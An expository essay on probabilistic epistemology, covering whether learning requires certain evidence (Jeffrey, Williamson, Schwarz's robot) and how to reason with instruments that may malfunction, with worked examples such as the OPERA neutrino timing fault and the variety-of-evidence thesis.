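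Reichenbach had proposed instead to break off the chain at some point, guess the probability there and improve the guess later. *Reichenbach's Posits Reposited* (Atkinson and Peijnenburg 2008) shows that the guess is unnecessary when the chain is long. In the paper's example, a bacterium has a certain mutation with probability 0.99 if its mother had it and 0.02 if she didn't. After 150 generations, the probability that a bacterium has the mutation is between 0.660 and 0.670, whether or not the colony's founder had it.

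In a short chain, unlike a long one, the starting value matters, so someone has to supply it. Suppose a man in Northern Ireland is Anglican with probability 0.8 if his father was and 0.1 if his father wasn't. Over three generations, the probability that he is Anglican is 0.56 if his great-grandfather was and 0.22 if not.

### Which chains fail

Lewis's multiplication is correct if b is 0 at every link, meaning that no claim could be true without its support. If a is also 0.9 at every link, the probability of the first claim falls to 0.

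Another kind of failure occurs when support comes very close to logical implication. If a approaches 1 along the chain and b approaches 0, both faster than 1/n, where n is the number of the link, the influence of the far end never shrinks to zero. In one of Atkinson and Peijnenburg's examples, a and b are about 0.92 and 0.17 at the first link, and about 0.9995 and 0.006 at the eleventh. The first claim's probability is then 3/8 plus half the probability at the far end. That could be anything from 0.375 to 0.875, and an endless chain has no far end to fix the value. If each claim and its neighbour imply each other, all the claims have the same probability, but nothing in the chain determines what it is.

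In every other chain where each claim raises the probability of the next, the first claim gets a definite probability. In *Probability without certainty*, Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2005) conclude that Reichenbach's position is the general one, although some empirical situations fit Lewis's reasoning better.

A defender of Lewis could object that the calculation takes a and b as given at every link, and ask whether they have to be certain. They at least don't have to be exact. If a is between 0.85 and 0.95 and b is between 0.1 and 0.3, and both are the same at every link, the endless chain gives a probability between 0.40 and 0.86. Uncertainty about the links makes the probability less precise but does not drive it to 0.

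A more serious limitation is that the result covers having a probability but not learning. In an endless chain, the 2/3 comes entirely from a and b, so an observation at the far end would make no difference. Atkinson and Peijnenburg also treat raising a claim's probability as necessary but not sufficient for justifying it. Their mathematics refutes Lewis's argument, but someone could still hold that an agent must be certain of something to learn from experience.

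### Jeffrey's radical probabilism

Conditioning supports the view that something has to be certain, but Jeffrey's rule does not, because it can change a credence without making anything certain. Jeffrey later defended a general position he called radical probabilism, which holds that rational belief doesn't have to rest on evidence that is certain.

Demski (2020) stresses in *Radical Probabilism* that this position still allows credences of 0 and 1. It is radical because it does not prescribe any one way of updating, not even Jeffrey's rule, which is correct only when rigidity holds. An agent may also change their mind by thinking. For example, someone who is 60% confident that 1,517 is prime may work out that it equals 37 × 41 and drop to 0. Conditioning cannot represent this change, because the laws of probability give "1,517 is not prime" a probability of 1 from the start.

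If almost any change is allowed, the view needs some way to tell learning from mere drifting. Bas van Fraassen proposed a constraint in 1984 that he called reflection. It concerns what an agent should think now about their own future credences:

P(A | my credence in A tomorrow will be r) = r.

Someone who supposes that tomorrow they will be 80% confident of rain should, on that supposition, be 80% confident now. Their credence today must therefore equal the average of the credences they might have tomorrow, weighted by how likely each one is. In the earlier tablecloth example, the observer's credence in green starts at 0.1, with a 26% chance of rising to 0.31 and a 74% chance of falling to 0.027, and the weighted average is 0.1.

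Brian Skyrms extended the idea to a whole sequence of credences. In probability theory, a martingale is a sequence in which the expected next value, given the values so far, equals the present one, like a gambler's fortune in a fair game. Skyrms's principle requires an agent's credences to form a martingale by the agent's own estimate. The credences may change, but the agent must not expect them to rise or fall on average.

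A betting argument supports both principles and needs no certain evidence. Suppose an observer has credence 0.1 in green but thinks this credence is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5 tomorrow, an average of 0.3. The observer sells a bookmaker a ticket for $10 that pays $100 if the cloth is green, and buys a contract from him for $30 that pays whatever price the observer puts on that ticket tomorrow. The observer considers both trades fair. The next day the observer buys the ticket back at the new price, $10 or $50, and the bookmaker pays the same amount on the contract. These payments cancel, so the observer loses $20 either way.

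A martingale that stays between 0 and 1 will almost surely approach a limit, so the martingale principle also implies that the agent must expect their opinions to settle eventually, although they need not expect to end up certain.

Neither principle applies to every change of mind. In an example by David Christensen, someone is about to take a drug that will make them confident they can fly. They should not become confident now just because they expect to be confident in an hour. Demski responds that a radical probabilist trusts only beliefs that result from a good process, which excludes those caused by disruptions such as drugs. Demski acknowledges that this is an interpretation and does not follow from the axioms. The agent must therefore judge separately which future changes would count as learning.

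An agent can also satisfy reflection and the martingale principle without learning anything. An observer who kept their credence in green at 0.1 forever, whatever they saw, would satisfy both and lose no money to the bookmaker. *Radical Probabilism Revisited*, an essay in memory of Jeffrey, takes up the related challenge of explaining how some judgments can be better than others if probabilities are subjective, and argues that it can be met. But the two principles can't meet it alone, because they restrict how an agent's opinions fit together over time and leave open how those opinions should respond to the world, which is the input problem again.

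### Schwarz's robot

Schwarz approaches the input problem by asking how to build a robot that learns well. The robot has a task, such as finding mushrooms, and is equipped with a camera and a database of probabilities about its surroundings. A red cube in white light and a white cube in red light can produce the same camera signal, so the signal does not establish what is in front of the robot.

One design attaches fixed probabilities to each signal. If a signal comes from a red cube 99% of the time in ordinary surroundings, the robot sets its credence in a red cube to 0.99 whenever it receives that signal. This is Jeffrey's rule with fixed inputs. But suppose the robot already has good evidence that the room has a red lamp, and is 90% confident that the cube is white and 10% confident that it is red. The signal is equally likely whether the cube is white or red, so it should not change those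 credences. The robot still raises its credence in red to 0.99 and loses what it had learned about the lamp.

Schwarz's next design reverses the direction of the fixed probabilities. The robot's sensor model gives the probability of each signal in each possible state of the world. When a signal arrives, the robot updates its old credences using Bayes' theorem. Under the red lamp, the signal is equally probable in both states, so the robot stays 90% confident that the cube is white.

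A fixed sensor model cannot improve with experience, so the final design moves its probabilities into the main database. The robot can then learn, for example, that its camera makes everything look redder at dusk. With this change, the update becomes ordinary conditioning on the signal S:

new P(A) = old P(A | S).

So the robot's credence in S itself goes to 1, which means it is certain of something after all. The database only needs a distinct tag for each signal, such as "A", "B" or "C", and the robot becomes certain of the tag when the signal arrives. It is still not certain of anything about mushrooms, cubes or light. It doesn't even need to be certain about the electrical event in its camera, because it needs no opinions about electronics. An engineer could replace the light sensors with another kind and connect them to the same tags without changing the robot's opinions about the world.

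Schwarz calls these tags imaginary propositions. They rule out no way the world could be, so they cannot turn out to be false. The probabilities that connect them to ordinary claims encode how the robot would change its mind on receiving each signal. The robot's credences about the world usually change as Jeffrey's rule describes, and the tag and the old probabilities determine the rule's inputs.

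This also handles the repeated glimpse that caused a problem for Field's proposal. Suppose the robot gives red, green and blue a probability of 1/3 each, and a particular signal has probability 1/4 if the cloth is green and 1/8 if it is red or blue. When the signal arrives, the probability of green rises to 1/2 and the other two fall to 1/4 each. The robot now expects the same signal from a second look at the same spot, whatever the color, so the second look changes almost nothing.

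Schwarz's certainty is much weaker than the kind Lewis wanted. Lewis's sense data were facts that a person could be aware of and reason from, while a tag is only a fixed point in a calculation, and the robot doesn't infer anything from it. Certainty about the tag also doesn't protect the robot from error. If its starting probabilities were strange enough, it could treat the signal from a red litmus strip as strong evidence that the strip was blue. Schwarz agrees that some starting probabilities are unreasonable but leaves open what makes them so.

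### Whether a machine has a boundary

The robot depends on a clear boundary between the signal and the system that receives it. Demski's essay includes an imagined dialogue about this boundary, in which an orthodox Bayesian tells Jeffrey that he would never design an AI to have uncertain observations.

The Bayesian admits that cameras are unreliable, but an AI can treat the camera's report as its observation and reason about what light hit the camera. If the cable is unreliable too, the AI can treat what came through the cable as its observation instead. At some point, bits enter the main system, and the system has to take them as given. The hardware inside the main system might also fail, but reasoning about that would be intractable, so engineers should handle it at a lower level, for example by running the same computation on separate hardware and comparing the results.

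Jeffrey's character replies that the error-checking is then part of the rational machinery. A brain may have no separate lower level that corrects errors before reasoning begins. Signals from the eye pass through a noisy nerve and several stages of processing. Even if one stage produced a perfectly certain observation, the nerves carrying it onward would soon make it uncertain again. He also suggests that a machine could attach a degree of confidence to each computation and repeat only the important ones, instead of repeating everything a set number of times as in the Bayesian's scheme.

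The Bayesian's best reply is that the system Jeffrey's character describes still has a boundary. A camera delivers likelihood ratios only if someone has built it to, and then the boundary is at the camera. Any system must turn its input into evidence somewhere, whether or not it treats that evidence as certain. Jeffrey's character concedes this but denies that the machine must represent the boundary as a special class of "sensory" claims. A machine that can be unsure of mathematics can learn by thinking as well as by sensing. A teacher might also want to give it uncertain evidence about abstract questions, such as how to approach a problem, which no camera could supply. The Bayesian admits that he has no complete treatment of uncertainty about mathematics but suspects that one exists.

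The engineering argument shows that a machine has to accept some input, but not that the input has to be a claim with credence 1. The machine could accept a likelihood ratio and multiply its odds by that ratio. The difference is often smaller than it looks, because a machine could instead become certain that "a message with a ratio of 4 to 1 arrived" and, with a suitable model of such messages, reach exactly the same credence about the cloth.

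The two designs need different amounts of modeling. A machine that conditions on signals needs probabilities for every way each signal could arise, including faults in the camera and the cable. One that accepts ratios doesn't need this model, but something else has to make sure the ratios are reasonable. Demski likes Jeffrey's idea of removing the boundary but has not found where Jeffrey shows how to build a system without one.

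### Williamson on evidence and knowledge

Schwarz's robot is certain only of something empty, whereas Timothy Williamson, in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), defends certainty about the world. He holds that a person's evidence is exactly what they know, so "the alarm sounded" can be evidence, not only "I heard a noise like the alarm".

Williamson's argument starts from how people use evidence to rule out hypotheses, compare their probabilities and choose the best explanation. Only propositions can play these roles. "The cloth is green" is inconsistent with the hypothesis that every cloth in the house is blue, but a bare sensation isn't inconsistent with anything. He then argues that the propositions have to be known, and that well-supported true belief is not enough. Someone who has watched many red balls come out of a bag may correctly expect the next to be red. If that expectation counted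 as evidence before the draw, people could add to their evidence just by making good predictions.

On Williamson's account, the probability of a claim on a person's evidence is its probability given everything they know, so each thing they know has probability 1. Under repeated conditioning, a claim that reaches probability 1 stays there permanently. Williamson instead recalculates probabilities from whatever the person currently knows, so a claim can fall below 1 if they stop knowing it. In another of his examples, someone puts one red ball and one black ball into a bag and draws a ball ten thousand times, replacing it each time. If every draw is red, they may reasonably doubt that they put in a black ball and so stop knowing that they did. The probability that they put one in can then fall below 1.

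A common objection concerns extreme bets. Suppose a bet pays $1 if the alarm sounded and costs a $300,000 house if it didn't. At probability 1, the expected gain is $1 and the listener should accept, but at 0.99999 the expected loss is about $2. Hardly anyone would risk a house for a dollar on something they had heard from their bedroom, even if they would ordinarily say they knew it. Lindley's bound on the error from rounding up to certainty doesn't answer this objection, because when the stakes are large, a tiny change in probability can change the decision.

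One reply in Williamson's defense is that nobody would risk a house for a dollar on a complicated truth of logic either, yet every Bayesian gives such truths probability 1. But a person's hesitation there plausibly reflects doubt about their own reasoning, which suggests that their credence is below 1 in both cases. Another reply, drawing on work by Jason Stanley and others, is that knowledge depends on the stakes, so offering the bet destroys the listener's knowledge that the alarm sounded. This avoids recommending the bad bet, but it has the strange result that offering someone a bet changes their evidence about a past event.

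Williamson can also distinguish probability on the evidence from the degrees of confidence that people bet with. This answers the objection as stated, but he then needs a further principle to get from probabilities on the evidence to what an agent should do.

Rescorla's point about misplaced certainty raises a different difficulty. Nobody can know a falsehood, so on Williamson's account, if the noise came from a television, the listener's evidence never included "the alarm sounded". The account implies that she made a mistake if she treated it as evidence, but she also needs guidance about what to believe after that mistake.

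Rescorla notes that the usual arguments for conditioning do not cover an agent who takes her own fallibility seriously. The familiar betting arguments assume that the agent has become certain of a truth. He cites a proof by Miriam Schoenfield that arguments based on accuracy work only if the agent is certain in advance that whatever she becomes certain of will be true, which an agent who takes her fallibility seriously cannot easily grant.

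As with Jeffrey's green jelly bean, someone can also learn more from an experience than the claim it makes certain. In one of Rescorla's cases, someone thinks a vase is blue with probability 1/4, green with probability 1/4 and some other color with probability 1/2. After seeing it in dim light, they are certain that it is blue or green, and 99% confident that it is green. Conditioning on "blue or green" gives a probability of 0.25 that the vase is green and an unrelated fair coin landed heads. Jeffrey's rule gives 0.495, which is clearly better. Rescorla concludes that conditioning is appropriate only when the new certainty causes the entire change in the agent's credences.

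### Binary trust as a policy

An agent can treat evidence as certain without giving it credence 1. They can decide to rely on it and stop considering the alternatives, while accepting that it might be false. Binary trust is then a way of managing effort, and arguments about whether certainty is rational don't settle whether binary trust manages effort well.

Accepting reports as true can greatly reduce the calculation an agent has to do. Twenty reports, each of which may be true or false, have 1,048,576 possible combinations. An agent who allows for error in all of them, and for any pattern of dependence between the errors, needs a probability for each combination, while an agent who accepts all twenty needs to consider only one. Independence assumptions and approximate methods make the graded calculation easier, but Schwarz notes that exact conditioning on a realistic model is often still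 intractable.

Schwarz speculates that a limited mind might approximate the ideal through a compromise in which the senses produce a single best guess about the surroundings and pass it on as the input to further reasoning. The senses could then use simple, specialized models, and the organism could act quickly, because acting on one hypothesis is much easier than weighing many.

C. Thi Nguyen's account of trust fits this policy well. In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* (2022), he argues that to trust something is to rely on it without questioning whether it will do its job. A climber with only one rope available can rely on it while worrying about it constantly, but a climber who trusts the rope does not think about it and can attend to the rock. On this account, people can trust objects such as ropes and phones as well as other people, and they need to because nobody has time to question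 everything they depend on. This trust does not require credence 1, since the climber who trusts the rope could still give a sensible estimate of how often ropes break.

The danger is that small risks add up unnoticed. If each of the twenty reports is 95% likely to be true and they are independent, the chance that all are true is only about 36%. A plan that fails if any report is false will probably fail, even though accepting each one seemed reasonable. Unquestioning trust also makes people easy to exploit, because a source that has stopped working, or never deserved the trust, can mislead them for a long time before they check.

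So the policy needs some way of reopening the question. The climber might inspect the rope before every climb, replace it after a hard fall and otherwise not think about it. How often to inspect it depends on how likely damage is and how bad a failure would be. The climber therefore still needs a graded judgment about the rope, but can make it before leaving the ground.

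## Instruments that may malfunction

Many instruments fail without any visible sign, so an agent often has only the readings to judge by. Even a working thermometer gives readings that scatter a little around the true temperature. A standard formula accounts for that scatter if the agent knows how large it is, but the formula can give badly wrong results when the thermometer breaks.

### Known noise

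Suppose an agent estimates that a room is at 20 degrees, with a variance of 4. The variance is the average squared error the agent expects, so a typical error is its square root, 2 degrees. A thermometer then reads 26 degrees, and the agent knows that the thermometer's noise has a variance of 1.

The Kalman filter, named after the engineer Rudolf Kalman, combines the two numbers:

new estimate = old estimate + K × (reading − old estimate)

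K is the Kalman gain, which runs from 0 for no trust in the reading to 1 for full trust. Richardson gives the value of K that makes the expected squared error as small as possible. If V is the variance of the old estimate and N is the variance of the noise,

K = V / (V + N).

Here K is 4 / (4 + 1), or 0.8, and the new estimate is 24.8. Its variance is (1 − K)² × V + K² × N, which is 0.16 + 0.64, or 0.8. That is smaller than the variance of either the old estimate or the thermometer's noise. If the thermometer's noise had a variance of 36, K would be 0.1 and the estimate would move only to 20.6.

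This is a simple form of graded confidence, but K depends only on the two variances, not on the reading. If the thermometer reads 40, the agent still moves 80% of the way, to 36, and ends with a variance of 0.8. Yet if both variances were right, the reading would typically differ from the old estimate by about 2.2 degrees, and would differ by at least 20 degrees in fewer than one in a billion billion readings.

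### Allowing for faults

The agent can fix this by adding a reliability variable, an unknown that represents whether the thermometer is working. Suppose 1% of readings come from a fault, and a faulty reading is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 100.

The probability that the thermometer is working and reads within half a degree of 26 is about 0.5%. The probability that it has a fault and reads in that range is 1% × 1/100, or 0.01%. The odds that it is working are therefore about 48 to 1, so the probability of a fault is about 2%. At a reading of 40, a fault is almost certain, because a working thermometer would practically never read 40 if the old estimate was right.

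| Reading | Kalman estimate | Probability of a fault | Estimate allowing for faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 22.4 | 0.1% | 22.4 |
| 26 | 24.8 | 2% | 24.7 |
| 28 | 26.4 | 25% | 24.8 |
| 30 | 28.0 | 93% | 20.6 |
| 40 | 36.0 | nearly 100% | 20.0 |

As the reading moves away from 20, the estimate at first moves with it and then returns to 20. The estimates in the last column are averages, which can mislead. At a reading of 28, the average is 24.8, but the best estimate is 26.4 if the thermometer is working and 20 if it isn't. The agent should keep both possibilities in mind instead of settling on the average.

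An agent using this model can detect only large errors. A thermometer that always reads 3 degrees too high will usually show about 23 in a room at 20 degrees. The probability the agent assigns to a fault then drops from 1% to 0.1%, although the thermometer is wrong.

An agent using this model can also reject a true reading. Suppose the room has heated up to 40 degrees, and the agent takes one reading after another, all of them 40. If each fault produces a new random value, six faults are very unlikely to all give 40. After six readings the agent is about evenly divided between a hot room and a run of faults, and after a seventh they are over 99.9% confident that the room is hot. But if a broken thermometer sticks at one value, a fault could also produce a hundred readings of 40, so repeating the measurement will never change the agent's mind.

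### How well scientists judge their own errors

An agent who uses such a model needs to know the size of the noise and the chance of a fault. These numbers usually come from the people who made the measurement, and scientists tend to underestimate both.

*Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff, 2012; first published in 1986) examined the recommended values of constants such as the speed of light. The stated uncertainties shrank steadily over the years, but new values often fell outside the range experts had given for earlier ones.

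*Not Normal* (Bailey, 2016) is a much larger study, covering 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities from medicine, nuclear physics, particle physics and comparisons between laboratories. Bailey took quantities with at least five measurements each and compared those measurements in pairs. For each pair, he divided the difference by the combined uncertainty (the square root of the sum of the two squared uncertainties). If scientists judged their uncertainties correctly and errors followed the Normal distribution, or bell curve, about 5% of pairs would give a result above 2 and almost none would give a result above 5.

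| Measurements | Above 2 | Above 3 | Above 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected from a bell curve | 4.6% | 0.27% | 0.00006% |
| Medicine | 18% | 7.4% | 2.0% |
| Particle physics | 16% | 7.5% | 2.4% |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 8.2% | 3.3% |
| Physical constants | 22% | 14% | 7.8% |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 35% | 23% | 12% |

The distributions differ most from the bell curve in their tails. On a bell curve, disagreements above 10 are tens of quadrillions of times rarer than disagreements above 5, but in the comparisons between laboratories they were only about three times rarer. The 1% chance of a fault in the thermometer example therefore looks too low for much real science.

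Importance and expertise did not reliably prevent heavy tails. The physical constants had some of the heaviest, though Bailey's sample covers only seven of them and the gravitational constant accounts for much of the effect. Six leading national laboratories produced results close to the bell curve when they measured physical standards such as length and mass, but their results had heavy tails in chemical analysis, such as measuring the mercury in salmon.

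In the comparisons between laboratories, each laboratory measured the same material without knowing the expected answer or the others' results. Physicists usually know what earlier experiments found, and Bailey found that their measurements agreed better when published closer together. One explanation is that researchers search harder for mistakes when a result looks wrong. If so, the agreement in published physics makes the instruments look better than they are.

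Some of the errors in the data were simple blunders. One laboratory reported the radioactivity of a water sample as 139,352 becquerels per kilogram, give or take 0.82, which was far from the correct value. Other errors had causes that nobody had considered. For five years, physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, measured the mass of the Z boson without knowing that local trains affected their accelerator. Current leaked from the railway line into the accelerator's vacuum pipe and changed the accelerator's magnetic field.

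### Neutrinos that seemed faster than light

In September 2011, physicists on the OPERA experiment reported that neutrinos, which are very light particles, had traveled faster than light. They had timed the neutrinos over about 730 kilometers through the Earth's crust, from CERN to the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy. Adam, Agafonova and colleagues (2011) reported in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* that the neutrinos arrived 60.7 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) earlier than light would have. That lead was six times the combined uncertainty of about 10 nanoseconds. If the errors followed a bell curve, noise alone would produce a deviation that large about twice in a billion experiments.

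That figure made noise a poor explanation, but it could not be used to distinguish new physics from an equipment fault, because either would have produced the result. Which was more likely depended on how probable each was beforehand. Suppose a physicist gave faster-than-light neutrinos a chance of one in a million and an undiscovered timing error of about this size a chance of one in a hundred. After the announcement, the error would still be 10,000 times as probable as the new physics, however many neutrinos OPERA had counted.

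There were good reasons to give the new physics a low prior. OPERA's result implied that neutrinos exceeded the speed of light by about 25 parts in a million. Neutrinos from a supernova observed in 1987 had matched that speed to within two parts in a billion, although they had much less energy than OPERA's. The OPERA physicists offered no theory to explain their result and kept looking for errors.

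The physicists found the main fault that winter. An optical fiber 8.3 kilometers long carried the time signal from a satellite receiver on the surface to the experiment's underground clock. In 2006 the signal had taken 40,996 nanoseconds, with an uncertainty of 1 nanosecond, and a portable atomic clock had confirmed this in 2007. When the group measured it again in December 2011, the signal took 73 nanoseconds longer. Someone had not connected an optical cable properly, so less light reached the clock's receiver, and the receiver responded late. This made the clock run behind, so the neutrinos appeared to arrive early. Once the physicists reconnected the cable, the delay returned to its old value.

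They also found that the clock ticked slightly too fast, which pushed the results the other way. After they corrected both errors, the neutrinos arrived 6.5 nanoseconds early with an uncertainty of about 11, which is consistent with the speed of light.

Repeating the experiment had not exposed the fault. In October and November 2011, CERN sent neutrinos in much shorter pulses to rule out a mistake in the statistical method, but the neutrinos seemed early again because the signal still went through the bad connection. A different detector helped much more. *Some Considerations on Neutrinos and on the Measurement of their Velocity* (2013) describes how a few particles called muons, produced by cosmic rays, crossed both OPERA and a neighboring detector named LVD each week. By comparing the times the two detectors recorded over the years, physicists could see that the fault had been present throughout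 the runs from 2009 to 2011.

OPERA's stated uncertainty of 10 nanoseconds covered the errors the group had thought of. Beauchemin and Staley (2026), in *Uncertainty*, argue that investigating what could have gone wrong is crucial to measurement even when it doesn't produce a number. OPERA fits that view well, since the group's search for faults was far more useful than the error bar.

### An instrument of unknown reliability

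In the thermometer example, the agent knew how often faults occurred and could recognize a reading of 40 as absurd. Many instruments give only a positive or negative result, and neither is absurd by itself. Bovens and Hartmann model this case with four variables in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*.

Suppose a factory may have leaked mercury into a lake. If it did, the fish probably contain mercury, though they may contain some from other sources even if it didn't. A scientist tests the fish with a meter that may be broken. The four variables are the hypothesis (the factory leaked), a testable consequence of it (the fish contain mercury), the reliability of the meter, and the meter's report. The hypothesis affects the consequence, and the report depends only on the consequence and the reliability.

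The model uses five numbers:

- h is the prior probability of the hypothesis.
- p is the probability of the consequence if the hypothesis is true.
- q is the probability of the consequence if the hypothesis is false, and is lower than p.
- r is the probability that the instrument is reliable.
- a is the probability that a broken instrument gives a positive report.

A reliable instrument is always right. A broken one gives positive reports at random with probability a, whether or not the consequence holds. If the hypothesis is true, a positive report therefore has probability pr + a(1 − r), and if it is false, qr + a(1 − r). Bayes' theorem then gives

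P(hypothesis | positive report) = h(pr + a(1 − r)) / [h(pr + a(1 − r)) + (1 − h)(qr + a(1 − r))].

In Bovens and Hartmann's example, h, r and a are all 1/2, p is 3/4 and q is 1/4. A positive report has probability 5/8 if the factory leaked and 3/8 if it didn't, so it raises the probability of a leak from 1/2 to 5/8. Trusting the meter completely would raise it to 3/4, and discarding the report would leave it at 1/2.

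The report also affects how much the scientist should trust the meter. Let c be the prior probability that the fish contain mercury. A reliable meter gives a positive report with probability c, and a broken one does so with probability a. A positive report therefore raises trust in the meter if c is greater than a and lowers it if c is less than a. In the example both are 1/2, so trust does not change.

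### One instrument twice or two instruments once

To get more evidence, a scientist could test the fish again with the same meter or borrow a second meter, and most people would borrow the second meter. Philosophers call the general idea the variety-of-evidence thesis, which holds that, other things being equal, more varied evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly, though Bovens and Hartmann found exceptions.

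To see why, consider only whether the fish contain mercury, and suppose that both tests are positive. If the scientist uses one meter twice, the two reports have probability r + (1 − r)a² if there is mercury. If there isn't, the meter must be broken, and the probability is (1 − r)a². The likelihood ratio is therefore

one meter: 1 + r / [(1 − r)a²].

With two independent meters, the scientist works out the ratio for a single report and squares it:

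two meters: (1 + r / [(1 − r)a])².

Subtracting the first expression from the second leaves a positive number multiplied by 1 − 2(1 − a)(1 − r). Two meters are therefore better exactly when

1 − 2(1 − a)(1 − r) > 0.

If r is 0.6 and a is 0.5, the left side is 0.6, and the likelihood ratio is 16 for two meters and 7 for one meter used twice. If r and a are both 0.2, the left side is −0.28, and one meter used twice gives the higher ratio, 7.25 compared with 5.06 for two meters.

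In the second case, the scientist begins with little trust in the meter but expects a broken one to give mostly negative reports. A broken meter would give two positive reports only 4% of the time, so a second positive report is good evidence that the meter works. If the scientist initially thought there was a 50% chance of mercury, their trust in the meter would rise from 20% to 38% after one positive report and to 76% after two. A positive report from a second meter would raise their trust in the first one less, because it is much weaker evidence that the first meter works.

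Repeating a test on the same meter can be better only if the meter is more likely to be broken than not and, when broken, gives negative reports more often than positive ones. The first requirement follows because the condition holds for every value of a when r is at least 0.5.

### A second positive report that lowers confidence

The scientist could instead use the same meter to test for another consequence of the leak, such as mercury in the feathers of birds around the lake. Bovens and Hartmann show that a second positive report can then make the hypothesis less probable.

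Suppose a leak would leave mercury in the fish only 30% of the time, and likewise in the feathers. Without a leak, each probability is 10%. The meter is equally likely to be reliable or broken, and a broken meter gives a positive report 90% of the time. If the scientist begins with credence 0.5 in a leak, the first positive report raises it to 0.545, and a second positive report lowers it to 0.523.

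Both consequences are improbable, so a reliable meter would rarely find both, while a broken one would report both 81% of the time. The scientist's trust in the meter falls from 50% to 18% after the first report and to 6% after the second. By then the reports are mostly evidence that the meter is broken, and the scientist has to take back part of the support they drew from the first report.

A second test on the fish would have raised the credence slightly, to 0.55. Testing the same thing twice would have been better than testing two different things, another exception to the variety-of-evidence thesis. Testing the feathers with a different meter would have raised the credence to 0.59.

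### Support from a related theory

A scientist may also come to trust an instrument more by learning the theory of how it works. Bovens and Hartmann show that this always strengthens the support from a positive report if the theory is independent of the hypothesis. But when the theory and the hypothesis belong to one larger theory and tend to be true or false together, greater trust in the instrument can leave the scientist less confident in the hypothesis.

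Suppose an instrument tests a hypothesis directly. The prior probability of the hypothesis (h), the probability that the instrument is reliable (r), and the probability that an unreliable instrument gives a positive report (a) are all 0.5. A positive report raises the credence in the hypothesis to 0.75. Now suppose that, before the test, an expert explains a theory that raises the instrument's overall reliability to 0.6. The theory is related to the hypothesis, so the instrument is 90% likely to be reliable if the hypothesis is true and 30% likely if it is false. A positive report now raises the credence only to 0.73.

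False positives occur only when the hypothesis is false and the instrument is broken, and the related theory makes that combination more likely. It raises the chance of a positive report when the hypothesis is false from 0.25 to 0.35, which outweighs the improvement when the hypothesis is true. If the hypothesis is improbable, the connection can help instead. At a prior of 0.1, the same figures of 90% and 30% give an overall reliability of 0.36 and a likelihood ratio of 2.71, compared with 2.13 for an independent theory with the same overall reliability.

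This matters for the Duhem–Quine thesis, which says that when an experiment contradicts a hypothesis, scientists can always blame the instrument or some other assumption. Bayesian accounts usually treat the hypothesis and the theory of the instrument as independent, which makes the calculation easier but leaves out cases like these.

### Instruments that repeat their errors

All of these results assume that a broken instrument behaves like a coin tossed anew for each report. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objects that scientific instruments seldom fail like this. An economist who calculates the same correlation twice on a computer will get the same answer twice, even if the data have nothing to do with the question. If the OPERA group had rerun its experiment with an identical setup and found early neutrinos again, other physicists would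 not have been impressed, because an unknown error would produce the same result again.

Claveau therefore treats a broken instrument as biased. With probability a it gives a positive report every time, and otherwise it gives a negative report every time. A second report from the same instrument must then agree with the first whether or not the instrument works, so it adds no evidence. The table gives the likelihood ratios for mercury in the fish under both assumptions.

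| Positive reports | r = 0.2, a = 0.2 | r = 0.6, a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One report | 2.25 | 4 |
| Two from one meter, random if broken | 7.25 | 7 |
| Two from one meter, biased if broken | 2.25 | 4 |
| Two from independent meters | 5.06 | 16 |

With biased instruments, a second independent meter is always better than using the first one again. Claveau also considered meters that share some possible faults but not others. The thesis sometimes fails for these meters, but only if each has less than about an 18% chance of being reliable. With r = 0.05 and a = 0.2, for example, the likelihood ratio is 1.26 for meters that share all their faults, 1.60 for fully independent ones and about 1.80 for some partially independent ones. These figures depend on how Claveau measures partial independence, so they are weak evidence of how often such cases occur in practice.

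In Claveau and Grenier's *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, the thesis can fail even for instruments that are probably reliable, once a hypothesis has several testable consequences. If the meter in the earlier example of the fish and the feathers is 90% likely to be reliable, and a broken meter is biased, the first positive report raises the credence in a leak from 0.5 to 0.67. A positive report on the feathers then lowers it to 0.63, while a second positive report on the fish would have left it at 0.67.

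Claveau and Grenier conclude that the thesis is at best an "exception-prone rule of thumb", but their exceptions do not all count against the same advice. In their comparison, fully independent instruments always give more support than instruments that share every fault. The feathers example counts only against using one doubtful instrument to test many different things.

Claveau's account of bias fits a researcher who reanalyzes data until the preferred answer appears, or a drug trial on animals whose biology differs from that of humans. It fits OPERA less well, because three years of data were still usable despite the bad connection. The late clock shifted the arrival times by an amount the group could measure and correct for. Claveau sets such cases aside. To include them, an agent needs a variable for the size of the shift as well as one for whether the instrument works. The agent can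 learn the size by comparing the instrument with a better one.

### Random error and bias together

Real instruments rarely match either extreme. A sound medical trial sometimes gives the wrong answer by chance, and a trial funded by a drug company may lean toward a favorable result without always producing one. In *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, Osimani and Landes model reliable sources that make random errors and biased sources whose reports still depend partly on the truth.

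In their model, the choice between repeating a study and running an independent one depends on whether a biased trial has a lower ratio of false to true positives than a sound one. Suppose a sound trial finds a real effect 80% of the time and reports a nonexistent one 5% of the time, so it has one false positive for every 16 true ones. A biased trial always finds a real effect but reports a nonexistent one more often than a sound trial does. Two positive results from the same setup are then better evidence than two from independent setups only if the biased trial also has fewer than one false positive for every 16 true ones. Its false positive rate would have to be between 5% and 6.25%, which is barely higher than the sound trial's.

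A more realistic biased trial might report a nonexistent effect half the time. If the agent thinks bias is as likely as not, two positive results have a likelihood ratio of about 6.5 if they come from the same setup and 10.7 if from independent ones. The agent's probability of bias affects these numbers but not which is larger. In their full article, *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023), Osimani and Landes find that the thesis fails in a considerably smaller range of cases than in the earlier models and holds in most realistic cases.

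The article also explains why a long run of agreement can be suspicious. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, a reliable instrument never makes a mistake, so a hundred positive reports on the same question look like excellent evidence that it works. But if reliable instruments make random errors, a perfect record may suggest that the instrument is unreliable.

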